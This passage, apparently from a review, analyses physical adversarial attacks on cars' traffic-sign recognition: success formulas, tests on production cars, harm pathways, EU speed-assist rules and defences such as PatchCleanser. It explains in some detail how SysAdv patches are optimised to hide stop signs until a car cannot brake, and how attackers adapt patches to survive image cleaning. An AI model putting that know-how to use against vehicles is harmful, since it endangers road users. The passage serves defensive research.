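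It can also make an improvement look unimportant. When Wang and colleagues used Zhao and colleagues' nested pattern in an RP2 poster, the poster's average success rate per frame rose from below 70% to above 80%, but its SysAA rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

### How far the formulas hold

Wang and colleagues prove that SysAA is never lower than SysHA when the attacks have the same rate in every segment. Their proof lists every pattern of success and failure across the segments and adds up the probabilities. With the exponent $m/n$, however, the terms for all the patterns add up to

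$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(f_i^{\,m/n} + (1-f_i)^{\,m/n}\right),$$

which in general equals 1 only if $m/n = 1$. If $f_i$ is 0.5 and each segment contains two memory periods, every factor is 0.25 + 0.25, or 0.5, so the terms are not a complete set of probabilities.

The conclusion still holds whenever the approach contains at least one memory period. Let $G$ be the geometric mean of the rates $f_i$, and $H$ the geometric mean of the failure rates $1-f_i$. A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean, so

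$$G + H \;\leq\; \bar f + (1-\bar f) \;=\; 1.$$

SysHA equals $G^m$, and SysAA equals $1 - H^m$. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power of at least 1 cannot make it larger, so $G^m + H^m \leq 1$, which means SysHA ≤ SysAA. The order can reverse when $m$ is below 1. With $f = 0.5$ and $m = 0.5$, the formulas give 71% for hiding and 29% for appearing, but in that case the car passes the sign before it has had time to store anything. In every case in the paper, $m$ is at least 1.9.

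A more serious weakness is that multiplying the probabilities assumes success in one memory period is independent of success in the next. The same sticker, camera and sunlight are present throughout an approach, so an attack that works in one period is more likely to work in the others. With five periods at 50% each, complete dependence would raise the chance of a successful hiding attack from 3.1% to 50% and lower that of an appearing attack from 96.9% to 50%. The true values probably lie in between. In the tests on cars, no combination succeeded in one run and failed in another. This is consistent with strong dependence, but it would also happen if each attack's chance of success were close to 0 or 1.

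The formulas also treat the success rate per frame as the chance of success over a whole memory period. At 20 frames per second, half a second contains ten frames. If the car stores a sign after a single detection, a hiding attack must succeed in all ten, and a 90% rate per frame becomes 35%, assuming independent frames. If the car stores a sign only after ten detections in a row, the same attack would almost always succeed, because it needs to hide the sign in only one of the ten frames. The test with the parked cars showed that one second of viewing is enough for the car to store a sign, but it did not show which of these rules the software uses.

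SysHA can also understate how useful a hiding attack is. It counts the attack as a failure if the car stores the stop sign at any point before passing it, even 5 metres away. At 30 mph, hard braking takes about 13 metres, so a car that detects the sign that late can't stop in time. RP2 was weakest within 15 metres of the sign and hid it almost perfectly beyond 20. If only the stretch from 30 to 15 metres counts and the car needs half a second to store a sign, the formula gives RP2 a success rate of 73% instead of 2.3%. This objection does not apply to speed limit signs in the same way, because the limit starts at the sign.

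Attacks that make a car read one sign as another need a different formula because, as Wang and colleagues point out, their success depends on whether a later reading replaces the stored one. If the first reading stays, the attack must work when the car first detects the sign. If later readings replace it, a speed limit attack must work close to the sign. The tape on the 35 mph sign is an attack of this kind, so SysHA and SysAA cannot predict how a car that stores its readings would respond to it.

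### What three runs at 5 mph can show

With no successes in three runs, the data cannot rule out a fairly high true success rate. An attack that works 63% of the time would still fail three times in a row in 5% of cases, because

$$(1-0.63)^3 \approx 0.05.$$

The one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore 63% for each of the 28 unsuccessful combinations, and the corresponding lower bound is 37% for each of the two successful ones. Both bounds assume independent runs, but three drives past the same printed patch on one afternoon may not be independent.

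Wang and colleagues say they cannot calculate statistical significance for a single combination because its results never varied, but the bounds above do not require variation. The researchers report that the overall rate of 6.67% is statistically significant ($p < 0.02$), and they doubt that a few more runs would have changed the individual results.

Pooling the runs helps only if each combination of attack and car has a similar chance of success. All 54 runs with the speed limit sign failed, which would put the upper bound on that chance at 5.4% if it were the same for every combination. But the results on the stop sign differ so much between attacks that this assumption is hard to defend. There is good evidence that these attacks do not generally work on production cars, but much weaker evidence that any particular attack would fail on any particular car.

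More runs would have been difficult. The team had to hang each sign, drive past it and circle back, which took more than two hours per car for 14 signs. They estimate that 30 runs per sign would take at least ten hours, during which the sunlight would change and affect the results.

The low speed may have made the hiding attacks harder. At 5 mph a car takes more than 13 seconds to cover 30 metres, which gives it many more chances to detect the sign. By the researchers' formula, with a storage time of one second, the white-box RP2 attack would succeed in about 15% of approaches at 30 mph but only 0.001% at 5 mph. Attacks that failed on the roof might therefore do better on a road, although the formula exaggerates the difference if success in one period makes success in the next more likely.

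That makes the two attacks that did work on Car 2 more striking. If the car stores signs within a second and the periods are independent, a patch must succeed in about 93% of the memory periods to have even a 37% chance of success at 5 mph. Either the patches were extremely effective against that car, or their successes in different periods were strongly correlated.

The tests leave out weather, darkness and traffic, but they do rule out map data as the reason the attacks failed. The researchers had put up the signs temporarily on a car park roof, where no map would list them, so the cars must have recognised them by camera.

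### Tests since 2025

Ma and colleagues have since tested an appearing attack on two production cars from leading brands. On a sunny afternoon, they drove the cars past posters they had generated, placed directly ahead or off to one side. One poster imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign and the other a "children crossing" sign. A passenger in the back watched the displays. Between runs, the team moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, so that a false sign from one run would not be counted again in the next.

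The false sign appeared on the display in 97% of runs. With ten runs per scenario, that probably means only one or two failures in total. The rate is much higher than the 6.67% for hiding attacks, and spatial memorisation predicts a difference in this direction. But the cars, signs and methods of attack all differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from memory. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that two cars and two types of sign are too few to generalise from. Testing ordinary street art of the same size and colours would also have shown how easily these cars display signs that are not there.

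Their simulations suggest that one detection is not always enough for an appearing attack. A simulated car stopped for the team's false stop sign in all ten runs, but never for an earlier poster by Zhao and colleagues. The software detected the earlier poster only at short range, too late to affect the car's driving. Under SysAA, such a detection would count as a success if the car stored it.

Other recent physical tests did not use a production car's recognition system. In 2026, for example, MohajerAnsari and colleagues attached RP2 patches to a real 35 mph sign and photographed it from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres, a range that a car travelling at 30 mph covers in less than a third of a second. Four ordinary classifiers read the sign correctly from the photographs in only 6 of 16 cases.

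*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for tests on real hardware in which the vehicle acts on what it detects. It cites an earlier study by Wang's team, which found that attacks that made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time could still have no effect on a complete driving system with tracking, planning and control. Both teams that recently tested production cars recorded what the display showed, not whether the car braked or changed speed.

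## When a misread sign leads to harm

A wrong symbol on the dashboard hurts nobody by itself. For someone to get hurt, the car or its driver has to act on the error, nobody may correct it in time, and another road user has to be in the way. As a product of probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it,

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{misread}) \times P(\text{acted on}) \times P(\text{not corrected}) \times P(\text{someone in the way}).$$

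Suppose an attack on our stop sign works on every approach and the car always acts on the misreading, but the driver corrects 99 errors in 100 and the junction is occupied one time in ten. Then one approach in 1,000 puts someone in danger. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a 100% success rate against a car's software is a poor guide to the number of crashes. An attacker can choose a busy junction, but has less influence over how the car responds and whether a driver is watching.

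### Three errors in three kinds of vehicle

The table lists what could still prevent harm after each of three errors.

| Error | Car that only displays signs | Car that adjusts its speed under supervision | Car with no driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed stop sign | Driver reads the real sign | Driver notices that the car is not slowing, or the map lists the sign | Map lists the sign, or sensors detect cross traffic |
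| Speed limit read too high | Driver reads the real sign | Driver brakes | Map holds the correct limit |
| False stop sign | Driver sees that there is no sign | Driver presses the accelerator | Map or other cars' behaviour casts doubt on the sign |

A missed stop sign matters least in a car that only displays signs, because the driver loses a reminder but is still steering and braking. When the car does the braking and the driver supervises, the driver has to notice that the car has not started to brake. At 30 mph, a car that normally brakes for a stop at a comfortable 3.4 m/s² would start about 26 metres before the line. A driver who waits until that point, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard at 6 m/s² needs 35 metres, and so stops about 9 metres past the line. To stop in time, the driver has to be checking for the sign independently of the car.

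A driverless car has nobody to do that, but if its map lists the sign, it may behave the same even when the sign is hidden from its camera. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, adds that a self-driving car would still sense cross traffic and brake. Braking prevents a crash only if the car can see the traffic early enough, and stop signs often stand at junctions where drivers cannot see it in time. If a parked van hides a cyclist until a car at 30 mph is 10 metres away, the car will still be travelling at about 17 mph when it reaches the cyclist, even if it brakes hard instantly.

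A collision in January 2026 shows the same limit, although it didn't involve a stop sign. A child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo robotaxi hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

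When a car misreads a speed limit as higher than it is, the danger comes from longer stopping distances. A car braking hard needs about 20 metres to stop from 35 mph, 42 metres from 50 mph and 120 metres from 85 mph, the limit that a car read from McAfee's taped sign. Adaptive cruise control keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, but it does not slow down for a pedestrian who has not yet stepped out. A driver will probably notice a car speeding up towards 85 mph on a 35 mph road, but may not notice a limit that is 10 mph too high. Checking the reading against a map can expose the error if the sign is permanent.

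A false stop sign mainly endangers people in the vehicles behind. It is also the easier error for an attacker to cause in a car that remembers signs, because one stored detection can be enough, as Wang and colleagues found in production cars. If the car detects the false sign early, it brakes gently and most drivers behind it can cope. If it detects the sign late and brakes hard from 30 mph, a driver one second behind has a gap of 13 metres but travels 20 metres before reacting.

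Radar and lidar cannot show whether a stop sign is real, because the road ahead can be empty either way. Mobileye told Ismail that its system gives less weight to an apparently new sign if other vehicles have not obeyed it. On a busy road, this could help the system recognize that a poster is not a real sign, but the first car to pass has no record of how other vehicles responded.

### When a missed sign becomes a missed stop

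*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether hiding a stop sign from a detector makes a car run the sign. It used a closed-loop simulation, in which the car's response to each detection changes its next input. Much of the same team studied production cars a year later.

The researchers printed full-size stop signs carrying five earlier attacks, stood them beside a real road and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4. They ran four detectors on the videos and measured how often each one detected the sign along each stretch of road. In a simulator, a car then drove towards a stop sign while the software randomly deleted detections to match those rates. If a detector had missed the printed sign in 60% of frames at some distance, the software deleted 60% of the simulated car's detections there. The remaining detections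 went to tracking, planning and control software based partly on Baidu's Apollo and on openpilot, a driver-assistance system. A run counted as a violation if the car crossed the stop line.

None of the five attacks caused a violation at 25, 30 or 35 mph, although one of them, RP2, had hidden the sign in 71.2% of frames. The tracker always picked up the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 20 and 15 metres away, despite Zhao and colleagues' patch.

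RP2's 71.2% also overstates the attack's effect. It averages nine stretches of road, and in the five farthest, YOLOv2 never detected even the unaltered sign. By the same calculation, the detector missed the unaltered sign 66.4% of the time, so the attack added less than 5 percentage points. Between 20 and 10 metres, the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

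### What the redesigned attack changed

Wang and colleagues then built SysAdv, a way of computing existing attacks with the car's movement and braking in mind. It makes two changes. The earlier attacks trained their patterns on every apparent sign size equally often, but a car approaching at constant speed spends most of its time far from the sign. By the earlier formula for a sign's width in the image, $w = FW/Z$, a camera recording $\eta$ frames per second in a car travelling at speed $v$ captures

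$$\frac{\eta F W}{v\,w^2}$$

frames per pixel of apparent size. The sign therefore spends twice as many frames growing from 20 to 40 pixels as it does growing from 40 to 80. SysAdv samples sign sizes in these proportions.

The other change limits the distances at which the patch has to work. Beyond the detector's range, the sign goes undetected anyway, and once the car is too close to stop, detecting the sign no longer prevents a violation. SysAdv therefore optimises the patch only for the distances in between. The table shows how often the simulated car crossed the line in ten runs at each speed. It leaves out speeds at which the car did not reliably stop for an unaltered sign.

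| Attack and detector | Speed | Original version | SysAdv version |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

Sampling realistic sizes and limiting the distances together raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points on average. Sampling realistic sizes alone raised it by 20 points, and limiting the distances alone raised it by 28.

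The last row shows that an attack can succeed by hiding the sign only until the car is too close to stop. The SysAdv patch hid the sign from YOLOv5 in about 98% of frames between 35 and 20 metres away, but in fewer than 5% over most of the last 15 metres. The car needed 20 metres to stop from 35 mph. From 25 mph it needed only about 10 metres, so it usually detected the sign in time. The single violation in ten runs at that speed required a further change that made the pattern smoother.

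The zero violation rates for the original attacks also depend on hard braking, since the stopping distances match a deceleration of 6 m/s². When the researchers limited braking to 3.4 m/s², which increases the stopping distance at 35 mph to 36 metres, the original FTE attack caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracking settings and 50% with those of another driving system, Autoware. With only ten runs per speed, a result of zero is also compatible with a true rate of up to 26%.

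Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their attack was white-box and that its effect on real driving systems is unknown. The simulated car also relied on its camera to find the sign, so a map could have prevented the violations. The simulation was further simplified by deleting detections at random, independently in each frame. On a road, hits and misses come in runs, which makes it easier for a tracker both to pick up the sign and to lose it again. Crossing a stop line is a traffic violation, but it causes a collision only if someone is in the way.

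In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a newer simulation in which a car approached a sign at 20 to 40 km/h. Without an attack, the car stopped safely at every speed. With a SysAdv patch on the sign, it stopped less reliably the faster it went. At 40 km/h, it missed more than half of its stops even after the researchers had shifted the patch's brightness 60% of the way towards that of its surroundings.

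The outdoor test was less alarming than the simulation. The printed patch had no effect between 20 and 12 metres because the camera could not resolve the pattern. It hid the sign in every frame only between 8 and 4 metres. A car braking hard from 40 km/h needs about 10 metres to stop, so one that had stored the sign before the patch took effect could probably still have stopped. The difference between the two results suggests that a patch's effect on driving depends heavily on the camera and the distance at which the pattern becomes clear.

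### Why not just knock the sign over?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) ask why an attacker would compute a subtle pattern, which takes effort and expertise and may not work on the car. The attacker could instead put a bag over the stop sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it down. Knocking it down works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them, so designers already have to build cars that cope with missing and misleading signs.

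The objection that an attacker could simply cover or remove a sign is strong for a permanent stop sign, because a map that lists the sign protects the car equally well whether a bag covers it or a sticker hides it from the software. The objection is weaker for speed limits. If someone removes a limit sign, the car probably keeps the previous limit or uses the one on its map, whereas an altered sign can give it a much higher limit. An attacker could put up a genuine 85 mph sign instead, but people would notice it on a residential street.

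One reply to the objection is that an altered sign may stay up longer because people do not notice it. Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less noticeable attack could be easier to deny and work for longer before anyone detects it. Morgulis and colleagues adapted their patterns to speed limit signs to make them less noticeable, and many people overlooked McAfee's strip of tape. But most participants in Ma and colleagues' survey thought that team's posters were unlikely to appear in daily life. None of these studies measured how long an altered sign would stay up before someone reported it, so this reply is plausible but unproven.

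There is only weak evidence that one altered sign would affect many cars. In the production-car tests, 28 of the 30 combinations had no effect, while a missing sign affects every car that relies on its camera, and human drivers too. An attack does have one advantage of scale, because cars of the same model usually share software and a design that works on one should work on the others. An attacker could put copies on signs across a city, but knocking those signs over would take about as much work.

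The best-supported reply is that the attack can affect only machines. People can still read the word "STOP" on most of the altered signs in these experiments, so human drivers would still stop and the junction would look normal. GhostStripe can even target a single car. This selectivity would suit someone who wants to harm a particular passenger or discredit a manufacturer, but not someone who wants to cause as many crashes as possible, since a missing stop sign endangers everyone.

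Gilmer and colleagues also warn that a classifier that resists small malicious changes is not obviously better if it reads ordinary signs less well. This trade-off matters because cars already make many mistakes on ordinary signs.

### Intelligent speed assistance and everyday errors

The European Union has required intelligent speed assistance (ISA) in every new car since 2024. Under the European Commission's rules, the system must be right about the speed limit for at least 90% of the total distance of a test drive, and for at least 80% of the distance on each type of road (urban, non-urban and motorway). It must register a new limit within two seconds of passing the sign. The driver can switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

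These requirements apply only to signs in good condition. The test excludes signs that are significantly damaged or vandalised, or partly covered by snow, dirt or foliage. It also excludes fog, heavy rain and blinding sun. A car could therefore misread every sign with a sticker on it and still pass. The preamble cites "vandalised" and "manipulated" signs as a reason to treat ISA as a best-effort aid and hold the driver responsible.

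Under the rules, the system warns drivers when they exceed the limit it has perceived, even if that limit is wrong. If someone alters a 30 km/h sign so that the system reads it as 80, it gives no warning at 60. According to the preamble, a numerical sign on the road should also take precedence over any other information in the car, including the map. This makes sense at roadworks, where the sign is newer than the map, but it also means that a misread sign can override a correct map.

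Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove three cars for just over 4,500 miles to measure how well ISA works in practice. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* reports the results by distance, which is how the law measures them, and by how often the car showed the correct limit after the limit changed.

| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit |
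|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

The two measures differ because most driving is between changes in the speed limit. If a car passes ten new limits in 100 km and gets two wrong for 1 km each, it is right for 98% of the distance but at only 80% of the changes. According to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, Thatcham did not count delays of up to two seconds as errors, so slow updates within the legal allowance do not explain the lower scores. Not all of the errors come from misread signs. The Tesla had trouble with electronic signs and with poor map data in the countryside.

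All three cars sometimes displayed limits that do not exist in Britain, including 5 and 100 mph. Thatcham warns that such a reading could make a car brake or accelerate sharply if its adaptive cruise control uses the displayed limit. The Tesla's errors were usually off by 10 mph, while the BMW made fewer but much larger errors. Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance told Auto Express that drivers turn the system off because it is not good enough, and a driver who does so also loses its correct warnings.

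Over 100 speed limit changes, the MG would show the wrong limit about 26 times without any attacker. None of the 54 attempts to hide a speed limit sign from a production car succeeded. Ordinary errors are therefore almost certainly the larger problem for drivers today. But they occur wherever a sign or map is difficult, while an attacker can choose a place where an error is dangerous and repeat it for every vulnerable car that passes.

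Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, is expanding its road tests to about 1,200 miles in at least three countries. Longer routes should reveal more everyday errors, but they will include a deliberate attack only if the testers add one.

### Crashes and violations on record

The clearest recent record of automated cars failing to obey stop signs involves school buses. American school buses have a stop sign on an arm that swings out while children get on or off. The sign moves with the bus and applies only while the arm is out, so a driverless car can't look it up on a map and has to detect and respond to it in real time.

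By late January 2026, the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 23 cases of Waymo robotaxis illegally passing its buses, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine, according to Blad. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025, but the Austin district says the violations continued. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating whether the recall had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*).

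The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that 2,895 vehicles are under investigation. It says most of the incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for fully installing the corrected software, and that Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions. There is no sign of an attacker in these violations, and they may not be recognition errors. A video from the bus can't show whether the car failed to detect the stop arm or detected it and wrongly decided to go on.

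Other American investigations concern different failures. NHTSA is examining nine crashes in its inquiry into how Tesla's supervised driving system performs in sun glare, fog and dust, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. Another inquiry covers sixteen crashes of Avride robotaxis. Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* reports that investigators watched videos of the cars moving into occupied lanes, failing to slow down behind other vehicles and hitting stationary objects.

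None of these accounts includes a confirmed case of someone tampering with a sign to cause a crash or violation. They cover only a few investigations, and such a case could be hard to recognise. A sticker might look like ordinary vandalism, and infrared light would leave no mark on the sign. Investigators would therefore need the car's camera images to see what its software received. The clearest example of a car acting on an altered sign is still McAfee's test, in which the researchers applied the tape themselves.

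## Defences built into the recognition model

A carmaker can train the recognition model to resist altered signs, clean each image before the model reads it, or run the model several times on different versions of the image. These defences are usually tested against particular attacks. A few have a mathematical proof, which covers every attack of a stated kind but no others. Nearly all these defences reduce accuracy on ordinary signs or take more computing time. They are separate from checks outside the model, such as comparing its output with a map.

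### Training on attacked signs

Adversarial training changes only the network's parameters, so the finished network runs as fast as an ordinary one. But the trainer has to decide in advance which changes to train on. The usual choice is a small change to every pixel, whereas a sticker makes a large change to one part of the image.

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested how much this mismatch matters. They trained networks on 16 kinds of sign from LISA, raising the budget in stages to 16/255 (0.063). They then attacked the networks with PGD on every pixel and with stickers on 40 stop signs, placed as in Eykholt and colleagues' work. The stickers were digital, so they did not have to survive printing or changes of angle.

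The same researchers also trained networks on rectangles that resemble stickers. Their version of the min-max objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{r,\,\delta} L(\theta,\, x + M_r\cdot\delta,\, y)\right],$$

where the mask $M_r$ confines the change $\delta$ to a rectangle at position $r$. To approximate the inner maximum, they slid a grey rectangle over the sign until they found the position with the highest loss, then ran PGD inside it. A quicker version used the gradient to pick ten promising positions and tried only those. The table shows the share of signs each network classified correctly.

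| Training | Unaltered signs | PGD on every pixel, 8/255 | Stickers on stop signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 24.7% | 25% |
| Small changes to every pixel | 97.0% | 86.8% | 42.5% |
| Random noise, with a vote over 1,000 noisy copies | 98.2% | Not reported | 62.5% |
| Rectangles, quick search | 95.8% | Not reported | 84% |
| Rectangles, full search | 92.5% | Not reported | 90.5% |

Training on small changes worked well against small changes, but the network still misread more than half of the stickered stop signs. Training on rectangles worked much better against stickers, but with the full search it raised the error rate on unaltered signs from 1.3% to 7.5%. A larger pixel budget would not have solved the problem, because at 32/255 the network classified only 65.6% of unaltered signs correctly and misread more than 90% of the unaltered stop signs.

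Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik tried 16 versions with different rectangles and search settings. The 90.5% comes from the best one, which they picked using the same 40 stop signs. The other versions scored between 71% and 88.5%, still far above 42.5%. Protection also weakened as patches grew larger than the training rectangles, which covered about 5% of the image. When a patch covered 25% of the image, a network trained with the quick search classified 58.7% of signs correctly.

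How well a detector resists an attack also depends on the attack used in training. Wu, Guo and colleagues, who developed the detector defence AdROD, trained one detector on attacked stop signs. This reduced the success rate of a SysAdv patch on stop signs from 72.8% to 19.0%. But a square patch on a person succeeded against this detector in 64.6% of images, slightly more than the 58.7% against an ordinary detector. A carmaker that relies on adversarial training therefore has to anticipate both the attack and the object it will target.

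### Cleaning the image first

Input cleaning tries to remove the attack from the image without changing the network. For example, JPEG compression discards fine detail, and local gradient smoothing (LGS) suppresses areas where brightness changes sharply. Other methods look for the patch itself. Segment and Complete (SAC) uses a second network to find and remove patches, while Jedi looks for areas with unusually high entropy, a measure of how irregular the pixels are.

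None of these methods guarantees anything about patterns it was not tested on. If $C$ is the cleaning step, an attacker who knows about it can include it in the calculation and look for

$$\max_{\delta} \; L\big(\theta,\; C(x + M\cdot\delta),\; y\big).$$

The search then favours patterns that survive cleaning. If the cleaning step $C$ has no useful gradient, the attacker can substitute a smooth approximation, as Athalye and colleagues did against thermometer encoding. An adaptive attack tests whether new patterns survive, which a test with old patterns cannot show. Many defences have failed adaptive attacks, including most of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner examined in 2017. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) note in *PatchCleanser* that LGS and another early patch remover also failed when Chiang and colleagues attacked them with full knowledge of the defence.

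Defences sometimes fail even against attacks that are not adaptive. Wu, Guo and colleagues computed patches on an undefended detector, pasted them into photographs and then applied each cleaning method. The table shows how often the attack succeeded and how long the detector took per image, relative to running without a defence.

| Cleaning method | SysAdv patch on a stop sign | Smoother SysAdv patch | Square patch on a person | Relative time |
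|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 37.5% | 58.7% | 1 |
| JPEG compression | 75.1% | 36.0% | 56.7% | 6.7 |
| LGS | 52.1% | 41.4% | 29.8% | 1.1 |
| SAC | 72.8% | 37.5% | 12.4% | 5.6 |
| Jedi | 65.5% | 48.3% | 33.2% | Not measured |

SAC removed most of the square, noisy patches, which resemble those it was designed for, but had no effect on the stop sign attacks. LGS and Jedi helped against the standard SysAdv patch but made the smoother one more effective. The smoother patch was weaker before these two defences were applied, so an attacker would give up some strength to get past them.

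Results on sign classifiers are just as uneven. In tests by MohajerAnsari and colleagues on GTSRB signs with RP2 patches, JPEG compression raised one network's accuracy by 8.7 percentage points and lowered another's by 9.0. Reducing the number of brightness levels lowered the first network's accuracy by 4.7 points and raised the second's by 4.2. A carmaker could not assume that a filter that helps one model will also help the model that replaces it.

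### Proving that a patch cannot change the label

Adaptive attacks can be designed to get around filters, but PatchCleanser, a defence developed by Xiang and colleagues, can prove that its result holds against any attack that fits its assumptions. It assumes that the attacker controls every pixel inside one square patch, anywhere in the image, and no pixel outside it. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence, and the defender only needs to know the maximum patch size.

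The defence hides parts of the image behind black squares, called masks, and classifies what is left. It needs a set of masks such that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever the patch is. If the patch is $p$ pixels wide and the masks start $s$ pixels apart, each mask must have a width of at least

$$m = p + s - 1.$$

If an image is 32 pixels wide, the patch is 5 pixels wide and the mask positions are 5 pixels apart, each mask must be 9 pixels wide. The first mask covers pixels 0 to 8, so it hides any patch that starts at pixel 4 or earlier, and the next mask starts at pixel 5. Six positions across and six down give 36 masks.

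To classify an image, PatchCleanser follows these steps:

1. It classifies the image 36 times, once behind each mask. If all the labels agree, it outputs that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority label and adds every mask in the set as a second mask. If all the resulting labels match the minority label, it outputs that label.
3. If no minority label passes this test, it outputs the majority label.

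In the first round, the model usually gives every masked copy of an ordinary photograph the same label. If the photograph has been attacked, the copy whose mask covers the patch tends to get a different label from the rest, and the second round checks whether that label can be trusted.

An image counts as certified if the classifier gives the true label $y$ behind every pair of masks when there is no patch:

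$$f(x \odot m_i \odot m_j) = y \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that the mask blacks out its part of the image. Pairing a mask with itself gives the single-mask case.

To see why this condition is enough, suppose an attacker adds a patch to a certified image, and let $m^*$ be a mask that covers it. Behind $m^*$, the attacked image is identical to the clean one, so the label is $y$. PatchCleanser could go wrong only in one of these ways:

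- All the labels in the first step agree on a wrong label. This is impossible, because $m^*$ gives $y$.
- A wrong minority label passes the second step. This is impossible, because $m^*$ is also among the second masks. It hides the patch, so the label changes to $y$ and the agreement breaks.
- A wrong majority label wins in the third step. Then $y$ would have been a minority label behind $m^*$. Every second mask would have confirmed it, because the patch was already hidden, so PatchCleanser would have output $y$ in the second step.

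The output is therefore always $y$, whatever the patch looks like. The argument does not depend on how the classifier works, so the method applies to any network.

Certified accuracy is the share of labelled test images that meet the condition. It is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack of the stated kind, as *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) explains. Checking the condition requires the true label, which a car on the road does not have. With a certified accuracy of 60%, a carmaker knows that the guarantee holds for 60% of the test images, but the car cannot check whether it holds for the sign ahead.

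The main drawback is computing time. With 36 masks, certification takes 666 classifications, one for each mask and one for each of the 630 pairs. Normal use takes at least 36, and more whenever the labels disagree. On large photographs, Xiang and colleagues measured an average of 672 milliseconds per image on one graphics processor, during which a car at 30 mph travels 9 metres. Using fewer, larger masks cut the time to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy from 62.2% to 44.3%. The researchers suggest running the masked versions in parallel or defending only some of the frames. *PatchCURE* (2023) applies the masks to a network's intermediate output instead of the image, so the earlier layers need to run only once.

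*PatchDEMUX* (2025) still describes PatchCleanser as the state of the art among certified patch defences for single-label images. On CIFAR-10, PatchCleanser's best version classified 98.7% of unaltered images correctly and certified 89.1% of images against a patch covering 2.4% of the image.

### Why masks are a problem for road signs

A black square over the digits of a speed limit sign may make the sign unrecognisable, whereas a dog is still recognisable with part of its body covered. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to GTSRB with the same 2.4% patch size. With normally trained classifiers, it certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of the signs.

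The researchers traced the failure to the centre of the sign. The smaller of their two networks misclassified about 3% of images with a single mask near the border, but 50% to 59% with any one of the four central masks. An image loses its certificate if any of the 666 labels is wrong, and none of the 651 speed limit images in the test was certified.

The patch in this test measures 5 by 5 pixels in a 32 by 32 image, or roughly 14 cm square on a sign 75 cm wide. The masks must be larger, about 25 cm square, and certification uses two at once. Certification therefore requires the network to recognise a sign with up to 16% of the image missing, although the attacker can alter only 2.4%.

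Training cannot remove this difficulty completely. If photographs of a 30 sign and an 80 sign differ only in their digits, a pair of masks that hides all the digits makes the photographs identical. The network must then give both the same label, so it can certify at most one of them. But if the masks leave part of a digit visible, a network can learn to use it.

Saxena and colleagues' mask-aware training teaches the network to do this. Every training image is partly hidden behind two of the defence's own masks, and the training minimises

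$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{(i,j)\sim\pi}\; L(\theta,\; x\odot m_i\odot m_j,\; y).$$

The distribution $\pi$ favours the centre, so one of the two masks comes from the middle 16 positions about 72% of the time, compared with 44% if all positions were equally likely. The defence does not change, so the proof still applies. The table gives results on 2,000 test images, in per cent. The last two columns show accuracy after the researchers added a patch computed for each image.

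| Network and training | Unaltered, no defence | Unaltered, with defence | Certified | Patch, no defence | Patch, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 97.9 | 93.8 | 1.7 | 76.1 | 72.8 |
| Small network, mask-aware | 97.3 | 93.2 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50, normal | 99.2 | 96.1 | 4.8 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
| ResNet-50, mask-aware | 97.9 | 93.7 | 60.0 | 80.7 | 85.7 |

With normal training, PatchCleanser slightly lowered accuracy both with and without a patch. With mask-aware training, it certified more than half of the signs and improved accuracy under the computed patches. Saxena and colleagues do not report how many of the certified signs were speed limit signs, for which losing the centre matters most.

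The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the normal training here used no masks, whereas Xiang and colleagues usually train their classifiers on images with large random squares cut out. That older training method might also have produced some of the gain from 4.8% to 60.0%.

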